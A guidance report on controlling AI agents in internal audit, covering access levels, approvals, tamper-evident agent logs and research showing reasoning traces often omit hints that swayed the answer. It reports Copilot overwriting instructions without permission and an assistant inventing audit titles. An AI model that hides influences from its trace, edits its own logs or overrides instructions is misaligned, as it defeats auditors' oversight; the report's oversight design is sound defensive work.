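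- With a chain of tools, each tool works on the previous one's output, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

In their illustration of a chain, one tool extracts 15,420 journal entries, another picks out 127 anomalies, and a third identifies 23 high-risk entries. If the extraction tool missed one subsidiary's entries, the later tools could not flag them, and the final list would look just as complete. The auditors therefore need a check between the tools as well as approving each tool separately. For example, they could compare the number and total value of the extracted entries with the ledger. The insurer's policy agent does a simple version of this check by listing the files it found and asking the user to confirm the count.

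Willig and Schreyer advise teams to watch how an agent uses each tool as they extend its access, but they do not specify how well it must perform before it gets more. The audit function has to set that standard itself, such as no missed exceptions on three finished engagements, and be willing to withdraw access after a failure.

### Where a person must approve

Even an agent with narrow access can do a lot of misdirected work before anyone checks it. KPMG's *The Future of Internal Audit with AI* (2026), from the firm's Dutch advisory business, distinguishes three types of agent: retrieval agents find and summarise information, task agents act when asked, and autonomous agents plan their own work and can direct other agents. It advises keeping people in charge of any decision that affects audit opinions, ratings or formal conclusions.

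The four levels below are this report's own combination of KPMG's types, Willig and Schreyer's stages and the documentation rules in Standard 14.6. No standard-setter has adopted them.

| Level | What the agent may do | Approval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and summarise | Read documents in a named folder | An auditor checks the summary against its sources before using it | Documents opened, summary, name of the checker |
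| 2. Run a set test | Apply an auditor's rule to items the auditor selected | The supervisor approves the rule and selection beforehand | Rule, list of items, result for each |
| 3. Choose steps and judge items | Select tools, interpret evidence, propose which items to report or clear | The supervisor approves the plan, and an auditor approves the decisions before they count as results | As level 2, plus every tool call and the reason for each decision |
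| 4. Start and direct work | Run on a schedule, instruct other agents, contact people outside audit | The chief audit executive approves the arrangement and any change of scope, and an auditor approves outgoing messages | As level 3, plus messages, instructions to other agents and human interventions |

The agent that tests 127 supplier payments is at level 3 because it proposes which ones to clear. If an auditor first wrote down exactly what counts as a valid approval, a level 2 agent might do most of the test, and the supervisor would have less to review. Baker Tilly's agent that requests documents has a simpler job but belongs at level 4, because a mistaken request can reach another department before any auditor sees it. For routine requests, an auditor could approve a standard message in advance.

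Too many approval points can be as bad as too few. An auditor who must confirm 127 decisions one by one will probably stop reading well before the end. A gambling company with 40 auditors instead put an approval point where a mistake would spread furthest. Its AI assistant combines findings into themes, then produces a table of the proposed themes with its reasons. The auditor can challenge them before the assistant drafts the audit report.

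### Who answers for the agent

According to the IIA, the chief audit executive may delegate to "other qualified professionals in the internal audit function" but retains ultimate accountability. Because an agent is not a professional, the chief audit executive delegates the payments test to an auditor, who may use an agent to carry it out.

The IIA's *CAE Bulletin* (2026) passes on a recommendation from the accounting firm RSM to treat agents as digital team members. RSM does expect experienced auditors to validate what agents produce. The comparison helps with supervision but works badly for accountability. The chief audit executive can ask a team member who ignores a warning sign to explain and, if necessary, discipline them, but when an agent ignores one, it is more useful to ask who approved the agent for that test.

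Each agent needs a named owner in the audit function who maintains its instructions, tests changes and can switch it off. The owner answers for whether the agent is fit for its approved tasks. An auditor who uses the agent to test supplier payments, for example, answers for that test, and the supervisor answers for approving the work. The chief audit executive answers to the board for the agents and all the work done with them.

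An agent's owner should not approve their own changes to it, because the IIA lists self-review among the biases that lead auditors to overlook mistakes. In a two-person audit function, one person can own the agent and the other can approve changes.

### Putting the rules in the methodology

IIA Australia's *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI* argues that methodologies designed for manual, deterministic work no longer fit how auditors use AI. A manual may explain how to choose a sample and who reviews the workpaper, but not what to do if the vendor replaces the agent's model during an engagement.

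KPMG recommends that the methodology describe the role of AI in each phase of an audit, including the review points and who is accountable. Standard 9.3 does not prescribe a format, so the rules can be in a manual or in the audit software. Software can enforce a rule, for example by withholding an agent's results until the supervisor approves them. Details that change often, such as model versions, belong in the list of agents, because they would soon make the manual out of date. Standard 9.3 also requires training on the methodology, so publishing the rules is not enough.

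### What the Dutch maturity model leaves out

Nashir, Valkenburg and Djairam (2026), in *Internal Audit in the Age of Generative AI*, offer a different way to plan. They wrote the guide for IIA Netherlands and the Dutch chapter of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists. One of them founded a company called AuditAgent.ai. Their model has five levels:

1. Prompting, in which auditors learn to give AI good instructions.
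2. A prompt library, in which the team shares the instructions that work.
3. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the function's own documents.
4. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up internal documents before answering.
5. AI agents, which coordinate work, monitor progress and check quality.

For each level, the guide describes skills and benefits, but not what the AI may do without approval, who answers for it or what record it must leave. The guide calls for approvals, testing, access management and monitoring for any AI used in audits, and proposes a steering committee under the chief audit executive. It does not make either measure stricter as the AI gains autonomy.

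The levels are a poor guide to risk. An agent that only tracks deadlines is at level 5, yet a level 4 system that can search every past audit report could expose far more confidential information. Audit functions also don't have to move through the levels in order. The two-person insurer built agents in Copilot, and its auditor describes no fine-tuning along the way. The levels are more useful for planning training and budgets. Nashir and colleagues caution that level 5 is not a goal in itself.

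They also recommend appointing an AI champion to coordinate projects and training. The role is sensible, but a champion's job is to spread the use of AI, so someone else should approve the agents.

### What audit functions have done so far

Of the three internal audit functions in the Chartered IIA paper, the 27-auditor team at a discount food retailer came closest to staged access. It began by using Google's Gemini in a controlled environment, with non-sensitive content and anonymised examples. It then added a tool that uses approved audit documents to answer questions. It is now testing a script that drafts findings from images of evidence, but does not use it for live reports.

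The insurer had trouble with change control. When the auditor asked Copilot to review an agent's instructions, Copilot often overwrote them without permission, and the auditor lost work. The auditor then told Copilot to wait for approval, but it might not follow that instruction. If the agent's owner saved a copy of the approved instructions and compared it with the live version before each engagement, the owner would at least see any changes.

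The gambling company's assistant also suggests ratings for individual issues and for the whole report, which involves more judgment than KPMG advises. Auditors treat these ratings as a first draft. The company has caught the assistant inventing audit titles and getting simple additions wrong. The company reports that drafting now takes one to two weeks instead of two to four, which suggests a saving of one or two weeks per audit, but it estimates the saving at two to three weeks.

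KPMG gives less detail about control in its examples. One anonymous client used AI to find recurring weaknesses in several years of audit reports, but KPMG does not describe the permissions or approvals. KPMG also presents an "AI Factory" that drafts much of a work program, requires human approval at every critical step and signals uncertainty when it cannot determine a result. It does not name any audit function that uses the AI Factory or report any results from its use.

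The gap between practice and advice is widest on ownership and methodology:

| Decision | What the four accounts describe | What advisers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| List of agents | None | A catalogue of tools, data flows, uses, owners and risks (Chartered IIA) |
| Approval for tasks | Specific uses, but not who approved them | A few concrete uses with a clear audit objective (KPMG) |
| Tools and data | Dedicated folders at the insurer, anonymised examples at the retailer | Least privilege and approved toolsets (Willig and Schreyer) |
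| Approval points | Confirmation after major steps at the insurer, a table of themes at the gambling company | Human approval of critical steps (KPMG) |
| Accountability | Auditors check the output, but no agent has a named owner | Defined roles and decision rights (KPMG) |
| Methodology | The gambling company gave its methodology to the assistant | Rules for AI in each audit phase (KPMG) |

The gambling company's assistant therefore works from the audit methodology, but none of the four accounts describes adding rules about AI to one.

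### Keeping the agent independent

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. Whoever controls the agent can create such a condition.

If the payments department uses an agent to check its own invoices and offers the results to the auditors, the agent is one of the department's controls, and the auditors should test it like any other control. If the compliance department runs the agent to check on the payments department, Standard 9.5 allows the auditors to rely on its work. The chief audit executive must document the basis for that reliance and remains responsible for the conclusions. The IIA suggests considering the compliance department's reporting lines, conflicts of interest, methods and evidence. All this takes time, and retesting some of the items would use up more of the time the agent saved.

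A shared platform is probably more common. At the gambling company, a central team develops the assistant and releases new versions, and the auditors customise it. Standard 10.3 requires auditors to work with IT, so the aim is not to separate the two completely. But a platform administrator may be able to alter the agent's instructions or see which payments the auditors are testing. If the payments department found out which ones, it could tidy its files before the auditors arrived.

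A separate workspace that only auditors administer would reduce both risks, and so would automatic notice of any change. The audit function would have to pay for the workspace and find an auditor able to run it, which would be hard for a team of two. Neither measure helps much when the engagement covers the platform itself, because the team being audited may be able to override it. The auditors would then have to work without the agent or hire an outside provider.

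Auditors can also compromise their own objectivity by sharing their tools. The insurer's auditor sees it as a benefit that other teams can build on the policy agent. But if the auditors run such a tool for another department, they may later have to audit their own work. Standard 2.2 presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The auditors can avoid taking on that responsibility by only giving advice and letting the department own and run its copy. Before any later audit of the tool, the chief audit executive must confirm that the advice did not impair objectivity, and choose staff for the audit accordingly. A two-person audit function may have to pay for an outsider to help with that audit.

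When a vendor changes its model, the change usually threatens reliability more than independence, because the vendor has no stake in whether the auditors find a missing approval. An accounting software company does have a stake if the auditors use its agent to test the controls in its own software. The auditors would then have to pay for a second tool or some manual testing.

KPMG warns that dependence on outside platforms reduces an organisation's control over models, data flows, updates and availability. An audit function can negotiate for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and should agree access to the vendor's logs in the same contract. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the owner also needs a set of past payments with known answers for testing each replacement.

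Auditors have to spend time building that set, and a small one proves little. Suppose a new version gets 2% of payments wrong, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes a test of 150 payments without a mistake is:

$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$$

A version that gets 1% wrong would pass about 22% of the time. The owner can catch more bad versions without a much larger set by filling it with difficult payments, such as those whose approver had already left the company.

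## Recording what an agent does while it works

As an approved agent works, software can save its steps in an agent log, a raw, time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls and outputs, along with anything a person did during the run. Auditors use the log when they write the workpaper. Willig and Schreyer call comprehensive logging essential, but the log is useful only if it has the right fields and nobody can change it undetected.

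### What to log

Researchers published several lists of log fields in 2026, and the lists overlap a good deal. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record about each action. Five cover the action from proposal to effect: the tool call the model proposed, any automatic check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, and its effect. The other three identify the data the agent used, the versions of its software, and, if another agent delegated the task, which one.

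Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, put approvals and waivers in the same log as the technical events, along with who made each decision, why, and any conditions. Otherwise an investigator has to piece these together from emails and configuration files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also includes the instruction behind each action, so that a reader can connect the action to a purpose a person approved.

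The table below adapts these lists to an audit test. The fingerprint it mentions, also called a hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a reviewer can tell whether a ledger extract is the one the agent used.

| What to log | The reviewer's question |
|---|---|
| Run number, agent name and version, and the auditor who started the run | Which run produced this result, and whom can I ask about it? |
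| Model version and settings | Is this the version that the agent's owner tested? |
| System instructions (the standing instructions the owner wrote) | What rules did the agent already have? |
| The auditor's request | Did the task match the work program? |
| Data sources, with date and fingerprint | Did the agent use the right data, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Each tool call and its result | What did the agent look at? |
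| Each decision to report or clear, with the rule and the evidence | Why did payment 84 pass? |
| Errors and retries | Which documents failed to open, and what did the agent do next? |
| Handoffs between agents | Which agent did this step, and on whose instructions? |
| Human approvals and edits | Who accepted or changed the result, and when? |

Errors and retries are easy to leave out of the log because the final result looks fine without them. Suppose the agent searches the payment system for an approval of payment 84 and finds none, then widens the search to include email and finds one. If the log includes only the second search, the reviewer won't know that the payment failed the first, stricter test.

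A log can also mention every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that a reader can recover from it. For example, an entry that records a query to the supplier database but omits the search terms and the returned rows covers the query without letting anyone check it.

They also prove that a log can't be used to check a rule if it lacks a field the rule depends on. For example, if a supervisor must approve the plan before the agent starts, but no entry contains the time of the approval, nobody can tell from the log whether the auditors followed the rule, however many other entries it holds. An audit function can avoid this by listing, before the first run, the rules it will want to check and the fields each one needs.

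This is what an entry for one decision might look like. All the details are invented.

```
run            supplier payments Q3, run 2
entry          412
time           18 Nov 2026, 10:42:07 UTC
agent          payment-tester 2.3, started by A. Brandt
type           decision
item           payment 84
decision       clear
criterion      work program, step 6: valid approval
rule applied   an email from the budget holder counts
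evidence       entries 408 (invoice), 410 (email),
               411 (list of budget holders)
confirmed by   nobody yet
previous hash  5d02...1b
hash           e83a...70
```

A reviewer can open entry 410 to read the email and entry 411 to check that the sender was a budget holder. A reviewer who disagrees with the rule can search for it and find every other payment the agent cleared on that basis.

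### How entries fit together in a trace

Monitoring software arranges an agent's steps in a trace, a tree in which each step sits under the step that started it. The software records each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and a link to the step above it. The trace shows which steps belong together, which a flat list of several hundred entries doesn't.

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common names for these steps, so that different monitoring programs can read the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses "invoke_agent" for starting an agent, "chat" for a call to the model and "execute_tool" for a tool call. With those names, the test of payment 84 might look like this:

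```
invoke_agent payment-tester      test payment 84
  chat                           model requests the invoice
  execute_tool read_invoice      returns the invoice
  chat                           model requests help with a scan
  invoke_agent scan-reader       second agent starts
    chat                         model requests the scan
    execute_tool read_scan       returns the delivery note
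  chat                           model requests the approval
  execute_tool find_approval     returns an email
  chat                           model proposes to clear payment 84
```

The indentation shows that the scan reader, not the payment tester, read the delivery note. In Honeycomb's monitoring software, the calling agent records the handoff and the second agent records its own steps under its own name. This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent.

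OpenTelemetry's convention requires only the operation's name and the model's provider to be recorded every time an agent runs. It also requires the agent's version when available, and recommends recording the temperature setting. The trace leaves out the system instructions and the messages sent to the model unless someone opts in. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, lists privacy and the volume of data among its reasons for letting users switch off the recording of prompts and answers. These defaults are sensible for a software company monitoring its own service, but an auditor who leaves them unchanged could end up with a record of the agent's operations and none of the text needed to check them.

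The convention also has separate fields for the model that the agent requested and the model that responded. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the responding model is "gpt-4-0613". A log with only the requested model's name would not show that a vendor had switched versions during an engagement.

OpenTelemetry still labels the convention "Development" and has moved it to a separate repository, so field names may change. Auditors who use the convention should save its version number with the log. They will also need to add their own fields for decisions to report or clear, because the convention is meant for general software monitoring.

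As Nian and colleagues point out, even a complete trace records what each step did but not which earlier results the step relied on. This limitation matters for audit. The tree above shows that the agent read an invoice, a delivery note and an email before it proposed to clear payment 84, but not whether it used all three. The invented log entry therefore lists its evidence explicitly.

### Logging at the tool interface

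The most convenient place to capture all this is between the agent and its tools. If every tool call passes through one standard interface, such as the Model Context Protocol, a single recorder can save each call's tool name, inputs, result, time and any error. The recorder works the same way for every agent, and the agent doesn't have to report on itself.

Recording tool calls before they run takes little time. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and either allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the testers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that error rate, an agent that made 635 calls while testing payments would be interrupted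 about eight times. The log has to include those interruptions, because a payment may appear to have no delivery note when the agent's search for the note was blocked.

A recorder at the interface still misses several things:

- It doesn't see text that reached the model some other way, such as a policy the auditor pasted into the request.
- It doesn't see a decision that the model makes in its own text. The agent can read an invoice and an email, then clear the payment without calling another tool.
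- It may see only the outside of a script. If the agent writes a program and runs it, the recorder saves the call that started the program, but perhaps not every file the program opened.

The agent's owner can prevent missing decisions by adding a tool used solely to record them and setting up the test so that a payment counts as finished only when the agent has called that tool. Each decision then passes through the interface like any other call, and a supervisor can check that there are 127 of them.

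### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if it can be edited without leaving a trace. An administrator could do this, as could an auditor who wants to hide a mistake, or the agent itself if it can write to the folder where its log is kept. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. The recorder should therefore run under its own account, and the agent should not have permission to change the log.

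A hash chain makes later edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, the two bars mean joining them end to end, and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes all the hashes that follow.

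Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Write each decision as the payment number followed by 1 for "clear" or 2 for "report", so that 842 means the agent reported payment 84. Start with zero. At each entry, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. Now suppose someone changes payment 84 from reported to cleared:

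| Payment | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 831 | 831 | 831 | 831 |
| 84 | 842 | 659 | 841 | 658 |
| 85 | 851 | 464 | 851 | 457 |

If the person changes only the entry, a reviewer who recalculates the chain will get 658 where the log has 659. A more careful forger would also replace the stored hashes, and the log would then look consistent. The only way to catch this is to compare the last hash, now 457, with a copy of the original, 464, that the forger could not reach. For example, the recorder could automatically email that copy to the company secretary at the end of each run. The copy protects only entries recorded before it was sent, so a long run needs more than one.

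A forger could easily cheat the toy version by also adjusting the third entry to get back to 464. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. Both misses were at the last entry, because their design stores each entry's hash in the next one. When they also stored a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries, they caught every edit and deletion. Neither method could detect a fork, which is a second version of the log with its own valid hashes. They caught all ten forks once they compared the log with hashes held outside the system.

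They put those outside hashes on a public blockchain so that organisations in a dispute would not have to agree on whom to trust. For internal audit, they consider a hash chain enough if the log is on storage that nobody can overwrite. Recording an entry took about 48 millionths of a second, or 0.03 seconds for 635 calls. The logs were synthetic apart from 38 events in the speed test. The results on tampering should still carry over to real logs because they follow from the mathematics.

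Few agent systems protect their logs against tampering. Nian and colleagues found such protection in only two of the existing approaches they surveyed. They rank logs on four levels: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, a hash chain, and digital signatures, which also let an outsider check who wrote an entry.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent reads the payroll through a route that bypasses the recorder, the next entry simply links to the last one recorded, and every hash is still correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they do not try to guarantee completeness. Auditors would have to find the missing event elsewhere, for instance in the payroll system's own access log. The chain also doesn't ensure that entries are true, so if a faulty tool returns the wrong delivery note, the log will preserve it.

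### Why a reasoning trace is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace can look like what a supervisor wants even when it leaves out something that affected the decision. For example, an agent might write, "The email comes from the budget holder, so the approval is valid." If the payments manager had left a note in the folder that said "already checked, all fine", the note might have affected the decision even though the trace never mentions it.

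To test for this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace records that influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint from an earlier Anthropic study. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and information the model was not supposed to have. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times. For the worst model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the traces acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases. For the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, they did so in 89.9%. Hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5%. This matters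 to auditors because an agent that can read last year's file will often see last year's conclusion.

The exact percentages are uncertain because people can disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. But the worst models would fall far short of full disclosure under any reasonable method.

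Keeping only the final answer would be worse. A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Some of these words, such as "source" and "pattern", are common enough that a model could have used them for another reason, so the figures for traces may be too high. The gap between traces and answers is still large enough that a supervisor who reads only the answers will probably miss a lot.

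Traces can mislead without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases in which a model took a clearly illogical step and carried on as if nothing were wrong. There were 2 cases in 172 questions for DeepSeek R1 and 5 in 114 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. When the researchers had the same models check the work in a separate session, the models flagged all seven, but they also flagged 81 questions in which the researchers had confirmed no such step. An auditor who relied on this kind of check would spend most of the time on false alarms.

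### What traces are still good for

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a trace can be useful without being a full account of what influenced the answer. Its researchers repeated Anthropic's experiment with maths problems that the models could not solve unaided. Some clues gave the answer, while others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written working, METR found only three in which the trace may have left out both the working and the clue. Another model, which saw the traces but not the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

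METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) supports METR's position by attributing part of the apparent dishonesty to incompleteness, since a trace may leave out a factor without misrepresenting the rest.

I think these results are compatible. A model can follow a note that says "all fine" without writing anything down, just as it can follow a professor's opinion. Matching one invoice to three partial deliveries takes several steps, and the trace will probably show them. A supervisor can therefore check the trace for matching mistakes, but cannot use it to rule out the influence of the note. To test for that influence, an auditor could remove the note and rerun the agent on the same payment several times.

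People can find errors in traces if the traces are short and plain. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants the same problems solved in six formats, some with a planted error. Participants located the error 95.5% of the time in ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 60% of the time when the model gave a direct answer. The most popular format, in which the model sets out a plan and then follows it, did no better than the direct answer, at 57.1%. Participants also saw errors in 19.2% of correct solutions in that format, compared with 7.7% in the step-by-step format. The problems took only about four steps, so reviewers may find a smaller share of the errors in a long audit test.

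Missing steps are much harder to spot than wrong ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people judged a model's reasoning about moral situations. They flagged an error in 69.0% of the reasoning traces that contradicted themselves, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped something important. They also noticed fewer errors when the model wrote in a confident tone. The study didn't test audit work, but auditors also have to catch omissions. If an agent never opened the delivery note, its trace may still read well. A supervisor is more likely to notice an empty "delivery note" field in the log than a sentence missing from the trace.

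A right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 237 traces and finds 24 that reached the correct answer despite an error. Most of these errors were harmless, but in two cases the model had no valid argument and reached the right answer by luck. An agent that clears a legitimate payment for a bad reason is also right by luck, and may later clear a fraudulent payment for the same reason.

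Researchers disagree about whether to log reasoning traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out because the traces vary from model to model, may contain private or proprietary material, and may be under contracts that forbid saving them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends keeping them, including the plans the agent rejected. For an audit function, the case for keeping them is stronger, provided the vendor's contract allows it. If the agent considered comparing suppliers' bank accounts with employees' and then dropped the idea, the supervisor would want to know. But auditors should label the trace as the model's working and keep it separate from the evidence.

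### What full logging costs

Storage is cheap. If the agent makes 127 decisions with five tool calls each, and each call takes up 20 kilobytes, the log comes to:

$$127 \times 5 \times 20\ \text{kB} = 12{,}700\ \text{kB} \approx 13\ \text{MB}$$

That is about the size of a few phone photos. The log can grow larger, though, because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new request. If the log saves each request in full and every payment has its own conversation, the first 20 kilobytes appear five times, the next 20 four times, and so on, which brings the total to about 38 MB. With ten payments in each conversation, it would be over 300 MB. Saving each message once and referring to it in later requests avoids the repetition.

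Records of an agent's work can take a long time to read. Thirteen megabytes of plain text is roughly two million words, or about 140 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reasoning traces make the task harder. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long traces as repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble following them when the model corrected itself or doubled back.

Searching a log by field leaves far less to read than searching its full text. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a log and looked for the automatic check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. The researchers chose both the failure and the search terms, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice. For the payments test, the supervisor could read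 the 127 decision entries, at about 60 words each, in half an hour and open the underlying calls only where something looked wrong.

Confidentiality is the hardest problem to manage when logging an agent's work. A full log copies every invoice, email and bank detail the agent read, so the people who run the logging software may be able to see documents they cannot open in the payment system. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to the full content in a store that fewer people can open. They also suggest logging each export to record who looked at what. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an assessor who needs three events out of a thousand can get three keys and read nothing else. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read all of it.

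Hashes protect short originals less well than they appear to, because someone with a list of suppliers' account numbers could hash each one and see which matches the log. A hash can confirm that a surviving invoice is unchanged, but it cannot recover a supplier's old address after the payment system overwrites it. It therefore makes sense to copy anything the source system might change into the log's restricted store, and to save only a pointer and a hash for documents that the company archives anyway.

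## Preparing and reviewing a workpaper made by an agent

A supervisor can't approve a raw log, so an auditor first has to turn it into a workpaper. IIA Standard 12.3 requires the chief audit executive or an engagement supervisor to guide the auditors throughout the engagement, verify that work programs are complete, and confirm that the workpapers adequately support the findings, conclusions and recommendations. The chief audit executive must also ensure that the function documents this supervision and keeps the evidence. Standard 14.6 also requires the auditors and the supervisor to review the documentation for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and the chief audit executive to review and approve it.

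How much supervision an engagement needs depends on its complexity, the maturity of the audit function, and the auditors' proficiency and experience. An agent has no professional experience, but supervisors can instead consider its results on past engagements with known answers. A newly approved agent on a complicated test needs the closest supervision.

Supervisors write review notes, which are questions and objections for the auditor to resolve. According to the IIA, auditors usually remove resolved notes from the final file, though a function may keep them in a separate record. Keeping them makes more sense when an agent did the work, because a supervisor's question about why the agent cleared a particular entry shows that someone examined its decisions rather than just signing the workpaper.

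### A workpaper for 15,420 journal entries

In Willig and Schreyer's illustration, a chain of three tools narrows 15,420 journal entries, the records that move amounts between accounts in an organisation's ledger, to 127 anomalies (unrelated to the 127 supplier payments) and then to 23 high-risk cases. The auditor has asked only for suspicious entries in the third quarter of 2025, and receives a report on the 23 cases, with charts and explanations.

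The illustration contains little more than the request and the counts, so the other details in this workpaper are fictional. The workpaper follows the IIA's basic format, which is advisory, and adds rows for the rules and the cleared entries.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference and title | JE-04, approval of journal entries |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2025 |
| Purpose | Find entries that bypassed the approval controls |
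| Source | General ledger extract of 6 October 2025 (log entry 12, with fingerprint) |
| Population | All 15,420 entries; count and total value match the ledger (log entry 14) |
| Rule for an anomaly | The same person posted and approved the entry, or someone posted it after the month had closed |
| Rule for high risk | The entry exceeds 50,000 francs, or affects cash or revenue |
| Results | 15,293 without an anomaly, 104 anomalies at lower risk, 23 at high risk |
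| Decisions | List JE-04a, with one row per journal entry and a link to the log |
| Work done by | L. Meier gave the instructions and checked the 23 cases; agent journal-tester 1.4 ran the test |
| Reviewer | P. Rossi, from 14 October 2025 |
| Reviewer's notes | 1. Does the extract include the Geneva office? Yes, 1,911 entries (log entry 13). 2. Eleven of the 104 are between 49,000 and 50,000 francs. Who posted them? Open |

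The two rules matter most here because the auditor asked only for "suspicious" entries, and a colleague could not repeat the test without them. If the second tool used a statistical score instead of a fixed rule, the workpaper would need to include the tool's version and settings, the cut-off, and the score for each entry.

The reviewer can check in seconds that the three results add up to 15,420, which shows that no entry disappeared between the tools. Only a comparison with the ledger would show whether the first tool had left out a whole office.

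Checking the links takes longer because the reviewer has to open them and judge whether the evidence supports the statement. An agent's explanation can sound well founded when it isn't. In a 2025 test by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, one AI model gave a client's lack of a "significant history of misstatements" as a reason to assume low risk, although the testers had given it no information about earlier misstatements. Newer models may do this less often, but a reviewer can only catch such an assumption by looking for its source.

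The second review note is still open, and the chief audit executive should not approve the workpaper until someone answers it. Eleven amounts just under the 50,000-franc limit could be a coincidence, or someone who knows the limit may be deliberately staying below it.

### Why the cleared entries need a record

The 23 reported cases are 0.15% of the journal entries. If the auditors conclude that the approval controls worked with a few exceptions, they are relying mostly on entries that the agent cleared.

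It cleared 15,293 entries because the second tool found no anomaly in them. If any of these were wrongly cleared, the rule failed to catch the problem, perhaps because the tool misread a date or treated a blank approval field as an approval. It cleared the other 104, which did break the rule, because the third tool ranked them as lower risk. A mistake among these would mean the third tool ranked the entry too low.

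Standard 14.2 covers both groups. A difference between the criteria and what the auditors find is a potential finding, which they must note and evaluate further. All 104 entries differ from the criteria, so the auditors can't drop any of them just because a tool ranked it low. Standard 14.3 requires them to evaluate the significance of each potential finding. They should also look at the 104 together, because a hundred small entries that one person both posted and approved might worry the board more than one large entry.

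When the auditors find no difference and need no further analysis, Standard 14.2 requires them to give assurance that the controls are effective. The 15,293 entries therefore support a positive statement, which a later reader must be able to check.

The record for the 15,293 entries can be short. For each entry, the list needs an identifier, the date, the names of the people who posted and approved it, and the result. A colleague can recompute every result from those fields with a simple script, so the agent doesn't need to explain them. For the 104 entries, the list also needs the reason for the lower ranking, the evidence, and the name of the auditor who agreed with the ranking.

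Willig and Schreyer expect the auditor to concentrate on the high-risk entries and leave extraction and screening to the tools. This saves time, but no person looks at the other 15,397 entries unless the review includes some of them.

### Sampling the entries that the agent cleared

A reviewer could read all 104 lower-risk anomalies in under nine hours, at five minutes each. The 15,293 entries would take about 255 hours even at one minute each, so the reviewer has to sample them.

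Call an entry a miss if the agent cleared it but a competent auditor applying the same rule would have flagged it. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of the cleared entries are misses. A randomly chosen entry is sound with probability $1-p$, and a sample of $n$ entries contains no misses with probability $(1-p)^n$. The reviewer looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

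$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This value is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Random sample with no misses | 95% upper bound | Number of the 15,293 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | about 5% | about 765 |
| 149 | about 2% | about 306 |
| 299 | about 1% | about 153 |

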